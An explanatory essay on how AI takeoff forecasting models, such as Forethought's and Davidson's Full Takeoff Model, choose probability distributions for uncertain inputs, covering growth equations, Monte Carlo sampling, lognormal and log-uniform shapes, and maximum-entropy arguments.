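# How AI takeoff models choose probability distributions for uncertain inputs

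## How takeoff models turn uncertain inputs into forecasts

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. A takeoff model is a set of equations for forecasting how fast AI will improve once it does much of the AI research. The equations are short, and most of the difficulty is in the numbers that go into them, such as how much AI speeds up research at the start or how quickly good ideas run out. Nobody knows these numbers well, so modellers give each one a probability distribution, which describes how likely its possible values are, and have a computer simulate thousands of futures.

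The idea behind the models goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could also design better machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". Putting probability distributions on the inputs to such a process is much newer. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the research institute Epoch AI, summarised 10,000 draws of the inputs to Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023. Epoch AI also published a second run with a more aggressive distribution for one input, the computing power needed to automate all productive tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also simulates many settings of its inputs, and states that only some of the values rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Modellers must still choose the shape of the distribution around each guess, and two people who agree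 on the guess can disagree about the shape.

### The feedback loop and the growth equation

Better AI adds to the research workforce, which then builds better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches expert researchers at the running costs of today's systems, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Several things slow this feedback loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks are hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more regardless of how many researchers there are.

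Most takeoff models borrow their central equation from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 as an account of how technology grows:

dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, E is research effort, and the constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the exponent λ (lambda) as the "stepping-on-toes effect". If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) is the "fishing-out effect", the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves.

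Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to read:

growth rate of A = δ · E^λ · A^(−β)

Doubling the research effort multiplies software's growth rate by 2^λ, while doubling the level of software divides that rate by 2^β. Growth therefore slows if the number of human researchers stays constant.

Automation changes this by tying E to A. If AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays the same, then software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort, so E = kA for some constant k. Put that into the growth rate and it becomes c · A^(λ−β), where c is another constant. Each doubling of software now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ on account of the extra labour and divides it by 2^β on account of the harder ideas. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Modellers usually write this as a condition on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to software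 research, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the whole exponent 1 + λ − β.)

One questionable simplification, made before any distribution is chosen, is using a single number, A, to represent both AI that is cheaper to run and AI that can do new things. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to trade these off. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model with one scalar implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper instead separates the two, so that capability widens the set of tasks AI can do and efficiency acts like growth in the number of automated researchers.

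The other is the power law. Raising A to an exponent is convenient, but Ord shows that it makes every case of faster-than-exponential growth reach infinity at a finite date. A slightly different equation, dA/dt = A log A, also grows faster than any exponential, but A stays finite at every date. Widening the distributions for λ and β doesn't cover that possibility, because no values of λ and β produce this equation.

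### From one doubling to the next

The time that software takes to double is roughly ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate. Since each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), it multiplies the doubling time by the inverse:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(β−λ)

Because β equals λ/r, the exponent can be written as λ(1/r − 1). So r alone determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, and λ affects how fast their length changes.

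Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, where each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The pace depends heavily on λ. If r stays at 1.39 but λ falls to 0.3, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration takes about 40 doublings instead of eight or nine.

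"Doubling time" can also mean either the time a doubling actually takes or ln 2 divided by the growth rate at its start. The second is longer because growth speeds up during the doubling. For the same case, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a starting growth rate corresponding to 4.5 months gives a first doubling of 3.94 months. The ratio between successive doublings stays the same, but the equation reaches infinity at 16.7 months instead of 19.0. Anyone who supplies a distribution for the doubling time should therefore say which quantity it describes.

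Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this family to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. No modeller expects actual infinity, so models usually include a ceiling. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that software has effective limits, the most it could achieve with a fixed amount of compute, and lowers r by the same amount at every doubling so that it reaches zero at those limits. The model also allows for experiments by treating research effort as a combination of labour and a constant supply of computing power. Labour's share, α, reduces the exponent from λ to λα, written as p, so r in this model is p/β.

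### A Monte Carlo run, step by step

Monte Carlo simulation means running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions, then counting how often each outcome occurs. Takeoff modellers borrowed the method from other fields. JCGM, the international committee that writes the rules for stating measurement error, describes the same procedure in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) as propagating distributions through a mathematical model with any number of inputs and one output.

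Forethought's model is simple enough to follow by hand. It needs random draws for four inputs: the initial speed-up in software research, the returns r, the number of doublings left before the effective limits, and p. To draw each one, a computer can pick a random number u, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and find the value with a fraction u of the distribution below it. If u is 0.5, that value is the median.

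As an invented example, suppose the program draws a speed-up of 6, r = 1.5, 30 doublings to the limits, and p = 0.4. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months, so the first doubling takes 3/6 = 0.5 months. The second takes 0.5 × 2^(0.4 × (1/1.5 − 1)) = 0.46 months. r then falls by 1.5/30, to 1.45, and the third doubling takes 0.42 months. The program adds each doubling time to the total elapsed time and repeats the calculation. After ten doublings, r has dropped to 1 and the doubling time stops shrinking, at about 0.28 months. Doublings then take longer, slowly at first, and the 24th takes two months.

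Davidson and Houlden then check whether a run fits at least three years of recent AI progress into one year. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone must deliver six years of software progress, or 24 doublings at four a year. In the invented run, the 24th doubling finishes after 12.3 months, so the run counts as a failure. With a speed-up of 6.2 instead of 6, that doubling would have finished after 11.9 months and the run would have counted as a success.

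The program runs thousands of times, drawing four new numbers each time. The forecast is the share of runs that pass, which Forethought puts at 57%. Adding more runs reduces only the random error in that share. With 10,000 runs, chance shifts a figure near 60% by only about half a percentage point, so nearly all the error that matters comes from the equation and the distributions.

Davidson and Houlden chose to draw r and p independently because their best evidence concerns r itself, the ratio of growth in outputs to growth in inputs. The two might be expected to move together, since both contain λ and α. But they reason that if the evidence suggests r = 2 and the draw for p is high, β must also be high.

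### One unknown number, or many different cases

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011), a manual for estimating people's contact with pollutants, separates variability, meaning real differences between individuals, places or times, from uncertainty, meaning a lack of precise knowledge. Either can make a quantity look spread out. Body weight is one of the handbook's examples. Weighing more people makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between them.

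Some questions mix variation with uncertainty unless they are worded precisely. The US National Academies give the example of the distance to the moon, which changes along its orbit. "How far away is the moon?" therefore has no single right answer, but "how far away is it at its closest point?" does. The same problem arises with r, the returns to software research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, and the differences between subfields may well be real. But a takeoff model needs the value of r at one developer at the moment when AI takes over its research. That value is a single number, so its distribution represents the modeller's uncertainty, which more evidence could reduce. A modeller who takes the spread between subfields as the distribution for r is using variation as a substitute for uncertainty, which is sometimes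 the best available option but needs to be justified.

Li and colleagues add real randomness by keeping the growth equation but letting improvements arrive at random moments. The date of their mathematical explosion then varies even when r is known exactly. If each improvement doubles the software and the initial expected doubling time is 4.5 months, the mean date is 19 months from the start, and the middle 90% of dates runs from about 10 to 32 months. Research on r would not shrink that range. Forethought's model has no such randomness, because its four numbers determine the whole run. Its 57% is therefore a degree of belief, not a prediction that 57 of every 100 actual takeoffs would go that way.

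The distinction affects how modellers choose a distribution's shape. If a quantity varies across enough cases, they can plot the cases and see the shape. They can't do this for a single unknown number, so they have to rely on judgement or on a theory about how the number arises.

### Four distributions

A distribution's density at x is the probability per unit of x around that point. Four densities cover most of what takeoff modellers use.

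The uniform distribution has density 1/(b − a) between two bounds, a and b, and zero density outside them. It has no tails (the parts of a distribution far from its middle).

The normal distribution is the symmetric bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its density is exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)), which is positive for every real number x. The squared distance in the exponent makes the tails thin. A draw has a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the mean, and about a one-in-a-billion chance of landing more than six above it.

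A positive quantity x has a lognormal distribution if ln x is normally distributed. If ln x has mean m and standard deviation s, the density for x above zero is exp(−(ln x − m)²/(2s²)) / (x s√(2π)). The median is e^m. The mean, e^(m + s²/2), is larger because the distribution has a long right tail, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does.

The log-uniform distribution has density 1/(x ln(b/a)) between a positive lower bound a and an upper bound b, and zero density outside them. Ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely, so a value between 2 and 4 is as probable as one between 4 and 8 if both ranges lie within the bounds.

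Cost estimators have long chosen among the same distributions. *Common Probability Distributions*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, warns that the normal distribution allows negative costs and durations and is less useful for risk, which is usually skewed. For takeoff inputs, the lognormal and log-uniform distributions are also convenient because they keep their shape whether a modeller describes the pace of progress as a doubling time or as a growth rate. Each of these is proportional to the reciprocal of the other, so if the doubling time is lognormal, the growth rate is also lognormal, with the same s. The same holds for the log-uniform distribution, but a normally distributed doubling time does not give a normally distributed growth rate.

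### From a judged interval to a distribution

Experts rarely offer a value for s. They are more likely to say that they are 80% sure a number lies between a and b, which modellers usually read as an 80% interval, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. On a standard normal curve those percentiles sit 1.2816 standard deviations either side of the middle. For a lognormal, then,

ln a = m − 1.2816 s and ln b = m + 1.2816 s

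Adding the two equations gives the log-mean, m = (ln a + ln b)/2. Subtracting them gives the log-spread, s = ln(b/a)/2.563. If the expert meant a 90% interval, the divisor is 3.290, and using 2.563 instead makes s more than a quarter too large.

Take an invented 80% interval of 5 to 20 months for a doubling time. The log-mean is ln 10, so the median is 10 months, and the log-spread is ln 4/2.563, or 0.54. The mean is 10 × e^(0.54²/2), about 11.6 months. The other three shapes can pass through the same two percentiles:

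| Shape | Possible values (months) | Median | Mean | Chance below 2.5 months | Chance above 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.1 to 21.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | any, including negative | 12.5 | 12.5 | 4.4% | about 1 in 800,000 |
| Lognormal | above 0 | 10 | 11.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Log-uniform | 4.2 to 23.8 | 10 | 11.3 | 0 | 0 |

All four agree with everything the expert said. They disagree by a quarter about the median and far more about the extremes.

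Unlike the other distributions, the normal puts about 1.6% of its probability on negative doubling times, which are impossible. In a program like the one above, a negative draw would move the simulated date backwards. A modeller will notice such draws and can discard them, but very small positive draws are easier to miss. The normal puts another 0.8% on doubling times between zero and one month, compared with about one in 100,000 for the lognormal. A draw of a tenth of a month means 120 doublings in a year, even without acceleration.

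Sometimes the expert also gives a best guess, such as 8 months. No lognormal fits all three numbers, because a lognormal's median must be the square root of a × b, which is 10 months here. The modeller must either override one of the expert's answers or choose a distribution with a third adjustable number.

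## The case for simple distributions fitted to judged ranges

In several published takeoff models, the modellers choose the shape of each distribution quickly. They estimate a low, a middle and a high value for each input, in several ways if the evidence allows, and fit a standard distribution to them. They then publish the model so that anyone who disagrees can enter other numbers. Davidson and Houlden, who work this way, call their model a "glorified BOTEC" (back-of-the-envelope calculation) and want readers to take at most one significant figure of its results seriously.

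The modellers' main defence is that the forecast is uncertain mostly because nobody knows the right values of the inputs, and much less because of how the program samples them. They make this point about drawing r and p independently, but it also applies to the shape of the distributions. If the median speed-up could be 5 or 15, spending a week choosing between a lognormal and a log-uniform distribution is probably a waste of time. Simple shapes also make it easy for readers to try their own assumptions, since someone who thinks the range for r is too high only has to change two numbers. Epoch AI built a public playground for Davidson's 2023 model so that readers could do the same with its inputs.

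METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes a similar case for simple equations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, counted 33 inputs in the AI Futures Model, one of which could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. (A leading company has an Automated Coder once it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.) METR's replacement has eight inputs and took about 15 hours to build and write up. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032, and METR concludes that the larger model's findings are fairly robust to simplification. This is some evidence that the details of the equations matter less than they seem to, but it doesn't test the shapes of the distributions, because METR changed the equations, ranges and shapes all at once.

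### Davidson and Houlden's inputs

The simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies the company's research labour by 900. Davidson and Houlden then sample these inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
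| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Diminishing returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |
| Distance to effective limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |

The median of a log-uniform distribution is the square root of the product of its bounds. So once Davidson and Houlden have picked a median, they need only one more number, the factor by which they multiply and divide the median to get the bounds. They use 4 for the speed-up, 3 for r and 2 for p.

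The range for the speed-up has the most evidence behind it. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated how much such a system would speed up AI progress, and the geometric mean of their answers was 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this to 10 for software alone, since they attribute half of recent progress to software. The same researchers' answers about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied 28. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, provides two more estimates. Researchers interviewed for it thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow them down by 40%, which, with some further assumptions, implies a speed-up of 21. Its forecasters also added up specific gains and got 5 for AI that matches the best human coders.

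The last estimate comes from the growth equation, with λ = 0.6 and a labour share α of 0.5. Having 30 times as many researchers raises the rate of progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Making each of them think 30 times as fast raises it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Multiplying the two factors gives a rate of progress about 15 times as high.

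These five estimates run from 5 to 28, and their geometric mean is about 13. Davidson and Houlden set the median at 8 because they want to be conservative and expect earlier AI systems to have found many of the easy improvements already. Their distribution has a third of its probability below the lowest estimate and only 5% above the highest. That may well be right, but they chose how much to discount the evidence by judgement, with no calculation to support the amount. The evidence is also thinner than five estimates would suggest, because two of them come from the same five people, who gave an answer nearly three times as large when the question changed.

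**The returns to research.** For r, Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate by Epoch AI from computer vision, where the efficiency of training doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They then adjust it:

| Consideration | Adjustment | r |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives access to more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Prompting, fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
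| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to invent algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Some of these steps rest on data. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. The 9/16 comes from Epoch AI's finding that efficiency doubled every nine months and OpenAI's figure of 16 months for a fixed level of performance. Other steps, like the 1.45, are guesses. Davidson and Houlden then set the bounds at a third of the median and three times the median, without deriving the factor of three from the uncertainty in the steps. A log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 has ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%, of its probability above 1, which matches their statement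 that progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate.

The distance to the limits is the least certain input, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. They assume that training the first such system takes about 10^28 calculations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Allowing for error in both figures, they estimate that human learning is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude more efficient. They estimate that improvements on human learning, such as better data and algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints, could add another 4 to 10. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so at that rate the total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude equals 6 to 16 years of progress. The distribution over this total is uniform, which is consistent with their usual log-uniform choice because it makes the improvement itself log-uniform, from a factor of 10^6 to a factor of 10^16.

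For parallel labour, the median of p is λ times α, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Davidson and Houlden consider this the least important input and allow a factor of two either way.

These distributions give a 57% chance of three or more years of AI progress in one year and an 18% chance of ten or more. The headline results are these figures rounded to about 60% and about 20%. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the chances are 41% and 12%.

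Davidson and Houlden also ran two variants. One allows for the time it takes to train new models, and its results barely differ. The other simulates the gradual automation of research beforehand, so it drops the last adjustment to r, which raises the median to 1.7. It also moves the limits three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only to 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the more aggressive inputs, which supports their view that the input values matter a great deal, at least for the more extreme outcomes.

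One of their conclusions depends directly on the bounds. They write that AI progress over a year could be more than ten times as fast as it has been, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift. Thirty years of progress in a year would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, and the distribution stops at 16, so no run of the program could have produced that outcome.

### What other models do

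Other modellers have used quite different shapes for much the same kind of input:

| Model | How it samples its inputs | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought (2025) | Log-uniform for three inputs, uniform for one | Surveys, past growth of software and research staff, judgement |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025, revised in 2026) | Simulates many settings, with correlations between the inputs for coding and for research taste | Data for some inputs, "intuitive guesses" for the rest |
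| METR (2026) | Independent triangular distributions | "Educated guesses" from other models and from asking around |
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson, 2023) | Two log-uniform halves that meet at the best guess, with correlations | Judged conservative, best-guess and aggressive values |
| Direct Approach (Epoch AI, 2023) | Normal for growth rates and fitted constants, lognormal for the rest | Published trends and internal polls |

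Davidson and Houlden explain their ranges at length, but in their main text they give no reason for the log-uniform shape. METR gives no reason for its triangular distributions, whose density rises in a straight line to a peak and then falls in a straight line. METR draws the slowness of automation from a triangular distribution, but it does point out that its equations use the reciprocal, speed, which therefore doesn't have a triangular distribution.

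Davidson's (2023) *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* uses the Full Takeoff Model to forecast the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. A footnote in the full text, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explains how he sampled the inputs. He took half of the draws from a log-uniform distribution between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half from a log-uniform distribution between the best guess and the aggressive value. The only exception is the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, for which he adapted a distribution from an earlier forecast.

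This rule can handle a best guess that isn't in the middle of the expert's range. In the earlier example, the doubling time is between 5 and 20 months, with a best guess of 8. If 5 and 20 are hard bounds, half the draws fall between 5 and 8 and half between 8 and 20, so the distribution matches all three of the expert's numbers. But the density drops by almost half at 8 months, which makes a value just below 8 about twice as likely as one just above it, and no expert believes that. The jump is probably harmless in a forecast that depends on many inputs, although it would matter if the model had a threshold near the best guess. The footnote gives the rule but no reason for it.

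Davidson also rejected draws that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which was plainly false in 2023. The program drew again until it found a combination of inputs that fitted the facts. One important input is the extra effective compute needed to get from 20% automation to full automation, and rejecting these draws lowered its median from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. Checking draws against the present is good practice, but it makes the distribution used in the simulation slightly different from the one the modeller chose. The median time from 20% to full automation was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Running the model once with every input at its best guess gave 5 years.

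Publishing the code lets other people check claims like these. According to the Open Philanthropy text, no sampled value ever falls outside the range between conservative and aggressive. But in its instructions for the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* describes those two values as the 5th and 95th percentiles. Both can't be true of the same run. If the instructions are right, each input falls outside its stated range 10% of the time. With ten independent inputs, about two-thirds of runs would contain at least one value outside its range.

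Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, instead forecasts when companies will be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. It estimates that computation from how much text a judge would have to read to tell an AI's writing from a human expert's. An ideal judge would need less text than a real one, so the model multiplies the ideal judge's amount by a "slowdown factor". Epoch AI polled its own staff about this factor and chose to "enforce" a lognormal distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. The 85th percentile is almost 30 times the 15th. Epoch AI called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective of its inputs, because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot AI-written text.

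Epoch AI doesn't explain its choice of shapes, but the choices follow a sensible pattern. The lognormals are for multipliers and limits, which must be positive. The normals are mostly for growth rates, where a negative value either makes sense or is very unlikely. World output can shrink, for example, and the program cuts off that distribution at a fall of 1% a year. Part of the specification is out of date. Its normal distribution for algorithmic progress has an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, which is the range from an internal poll that Epoch AI reported replacing in July 2023. The main text now gives 0.244 to 0.775.

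*AI 2027* gave doubling times lognormal distributions. For the later AI Futures Model, the same group adjusted the results by hand after running the simulation. Eli Lifland moved the 90th percentile of his timeline forecast from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. In 2023, Davidson similarly widened his 80% interval by eye from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years, to allow for sudden jumps in progress and for delays that the model left out. So these modellers don't expect the tails of their simulations to be right. They use simple distributions to get a first answer and add the missing uncertainty at the end, which is reasonable as long as readers see the adjusted figures.

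Modellers also revise their numbers often. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the model came out. When forecasts change this quickly, it makes sense that modellers don't spend long on the shape of each input's distribution.

### Sums and products of many causes

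A modeller could defend the standard shapes with general arguments, even if the documentation doesn't. The best known is the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent terms is approximately normal, whatever the shapes of the terms' distributions, if no single term contributes more than a small part of the variance. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, a product of many independent positive factors is approximately lognormal under the same condition on the logarithms.

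For a single unknown number such as r, the relevant terms are the errors in the modeller's estimate. Davidson and Houlden estimate r by multiplying a starting value by four adjustments and then subtracting a fifth, which has about the same effect as multiplying by 0.7. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these six numbers has an 80% interval that extends a factor of 1.5 either way. If the errors are independent, their variances add on the log scale, and the combined 80% interval extends a factor of 1.5^√6, or about 2.7, either way. That is close to the factor of 3 that Davidson and Houlden chose, although theirs is a hard bound.

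If all six errors point in the same direction, they multiply to a factor of 1.5^6, or more than 11. One person, or two working together, made all six judgements, and someone who is too optimistic about AI in one step may well be too optimistic in the others. So it is doubtful that the errors are independent, and whether they are affects the range much more than the choice of shape does. To the extent that the theorem applies, it favours a lognormal distribution for r over the log-uniform one.

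The distance to effective limits is a good test of the other condition. For the part beyond human learning, Davidson and Houlden list seven possible gains. The largest, a factor of 10 to 100,000, comes from training on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. The others range from a factor of 3–10 for better coordination between AIs to a factor of 3–300 for better data. Multiplying the low ends together gives about 10^4, and the high ends about 10^14. They lowered the upper figure to 10^10 because they suspected some gains overlap.

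Adding up all the lows and all the highs only makes sense if the seven gains rise and fall together. If they are instead independent, and each is log-uniform within its own range, the middle 80% of the total runs from about 7 to 11 orders of magnitude, compared with 5 to 13 for a uniform distribution from 4 to 14. The total still isn't very close to lognormal, because about two-thirds of its variance comes from a single factor, the gain from more data.

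Even where the theorem works well, it describes the middle of the distribution much better than the tails. For instance, the product of the seven gains can't exceed 10^14, but a lognormal fitted to it gives some probability to higher values. The theorem is almost no help with p, which is the product of just two numbers.

### Maximum entropy

A different argument starts from what the modeller knows, and doesn't need the quantity to have many causes. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957 that someone who knows only a few facts about a quantity should choose the distribution that fits those facts and has the greatest entropy. For a density f, the entropy is

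H(f) = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx

and it is larger when the distribution is more spread out. If the only known facts are the mean μ and the variance σ², and x can be any real number, then the normal distribution has the greatest entropy.

Let g be the normal density with mean μ and variance σ². For any other density f, the integral ∫ f ln(f/g) dx is never negative, so the entropy H(f) is at most −∫ f ln g dx. Since ln g(x) is a constant minus (x − μ)²/(2σ²), this last integral depends on f only through its mean and variance. It therefore equals H(g) for every f with the same mean and variance as g, so no such f has more entropy than g.

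Modellers rarely know only the mean and variance of an input. They usually know that it is positive, which rules out the normal distribution, and their judgements come as a range with a best guess. Different information leads to different distributions. Knowing only two bounds gives the uniform distribution. Knowing only the mean of a positive quantity gives the exponential distribution, which is a poor choice for a doubling time because its density is highest at zero. Knowing the mean and variance of ln x gives the lognormal.

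The maximum-entropy distribution also depends on how the modeller measures the quantity. Suppose the modeller knows only that a doubling time lies between 5 and 20 months. Maximizing entropy over the number of months gives a uniform distribution with a median of 12.5 months. Maximizing it over the growth rate, which runs from 0.6 to 2.4 doublings a year, gives a median of 1.5 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 8 months. Maximizing it over the logarithm of the doubling time gives a log-uniform distribution with a median of 10 months. All three calculations use the same information, and the maximum-entropy principle doesn't determine which is right.

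If a modeller has some other reason to work with logarithms, though, the maximum entropy principle supports Davidson's 2023 rule. Given two hard bounds and a median, the distribution with the greatest entropy on the log scale is flat on each side of the median, which matches the two log-uniform halves in his rule. Without a specified median, it is the single log-uniform distribution that he and Houlden used two years later. But this only works if the bounds are hard. If the low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, as in the instructions for the code, the modeller can always increase the entropy by stretching the outer 5% on each side further out, so no distribution has the greatest entropy.

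### Ignorance of scale

The usual reason for working with logarithms is that the modeller doesn't know even roughly how large the quantity is. The statistician Harold Jeffreys argued in the 1930s that someone in that position should use a density proportional to 1/x, because their distribution shouldn't change when the units do, say from months to days. If x has density f, then cx has density f(y/c)/c at y. Setting this equal to f(y) for every positive c, and then choosing y = c, gives f(c) = f(1)/c. The density is therefore proportional to 1/x, which is the formula for the log-uniform distribution.

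However, the area under 1/x is infinite over the positive numbers, both near zero and towards infinity, so a program can't draw from it until the modeller adds two bounds. Someone ignorant of the scale would have no basis for choosing these bounds, yet the results depend on them. With bounds of 2 and 32, the chance of a speed-up above 8 is 50%. Raising the upper bound to 64 increases that chance to 60%.

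A speed-up also has a natural reference point at 1, which means no speed-up. A modeller could just as well claim ignorance about the scale of the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1), which runs from 1 to 31 if the speed-up runs from 2 to 32. A log-uniform distribution for the extra speed gives a median speed-up of 6.6 instead of 8. The distance to effective limits involves a similar choice. If the modeller doesn't know the scale of the improvement factor, the number of orders of magnitude is uniform between 6 and 16, with a median of 11. If the modeller doesn't know the scale of the number of orders of magnitude, that number is log-uniform, with a median of 9.8. Epoch AI made a choice of the second kind in 2023, when it gave a lognormal distribution to the number of orders of magnitude by which algorithms could still improve.

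Even for r, where the argument seems most promising, the model settles the unit. The size of r does depend on how researchers measure software, and Davidson and Houlden doubled their estimate when they switched from counting improvements in training efficiency to counting those in useful labour. But r shows whether progress accelerates only when software is measured by useful labour. Davidson and Houlden also have evidence about the scale. They derived the 1.2 estimate for r in six steps, and they collected five estimates of the speed-up that all lie between 5 and 28. A distribution that peaks near the estimate and falls gradually on both sides would represent that knowledge better than one that is flat on the log scale and ends abruptly at 3.6.

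## The case for deriving the distribution from the growth process

The arguments for standard shapes start from what a modeller knows about a number. A stricter view is that the shape should follow from the process that produces the number. If a modeller can write down how AI capabilities grow, including how irregularly, they can derive the distribution of the doubling time mathematically instead of choosing one. This view came up in a 2025 online argument about *AI 2027*, which used lognormal distributions for doubling times.

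### Growth rates and doubling times

Because a constant growth rate g gives a doubling time of ln 2/g, a modeller who chooses a distribution for the growth rate has also chosen one for the doubling time. If the growth rate has density f, the density of the doubling time at t is

f(ln 2/t) × ln 2/t²

The factor ln 2/t² appears because the same small change in g barely changes a short doubling time but changes a long one a lot. A lognormal distribution stays lognormal after this conversion, but a normal distribution doesn't stay normal.

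Suppose an expert is 80% sure that some capability doubles between one and three times a year, which is the same as a doubling time of 4 to 12 months. Three modellers could each fit a familiar curve to that answer:

| Choice | Median doubling time | Chance below 2 months | Chance above 5 years, or of never doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth rate | 6 months | 1 in 7 million | 1.1% |
| Normal doubling time | 8 months | 2.7% | practically 0 |
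| Lognormal for either | 6.9 months | 0.2% | 1 in 4 million |

A normal distribution over the growth rate almost rules out very fast doublings but leaves some probability on growth close to zero, where the doubling time becomes enormous. Even if the modeller discards the negative rates, the mean doubling time is infinite, so the average over a simulation never converges, no matter how many draws the program makes. A normal distribution over the doubling time avoids this problem with slow growth but puts far more probability on very fast growth, including 0.5% on negative doubling times.

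Finance has the same problem with investment returns. *Returns and Doubling Times* (Buchen, Partington and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an investment with a doubling time of minus five years (a halving time of five years) in its first year and plus five years in its second. The average is zero, which would wrongly imply that the money doubled instantly. The paper also converts each period's return on a US stock index from 1988 to 2013 into a doubling time. The average was 0.8 years with weekly data and minus 1.9 years with monthly data, although the index took about 7.3 years to double. Averaging the growth rates first and then converting that average into a doubling time gives the right answer.

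The process that produces a growth rate can suggest which quantity should have the simple distribution. Effective compute, for example, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If a modeller has independent normal distributions for those two rates, the total rate is also normal, which means the doubling time can't be normal.

### The time a random process takes to double

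Now suppose the growth rate varies from month to month instead of staying constant. Let Y be the logarithm of the growing quantity. Each month Y rises by ν on average, with standard deviation σ, and each month's change is independent of the others. In continuous time, Y follows Brownian motion with drift, and the quantity itself follows geometric Brownian motion, a common model of share prices.

The quantity has doubled once Y has gained ln 2. The time until that first happens has the inverse Gaussian distribution, with density

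f(t) = ln 2 / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(ln 2 − νt)²/(2σ²t))

The mean doubling time is easy to find without the density. Y gains ν a month on average and has gained exactly ln 2 at the moment of doubling, so the mean time is ln 2/ν. Buchen and colleagues show that the variance is σ² ln 2/ν³. Statisticians usually describe the distribution by its mean and a "shape parameter", the cube of the mean divided by the variance. Here it equals (ln 2)²/σ², so it shrinks as growth gets noisier.

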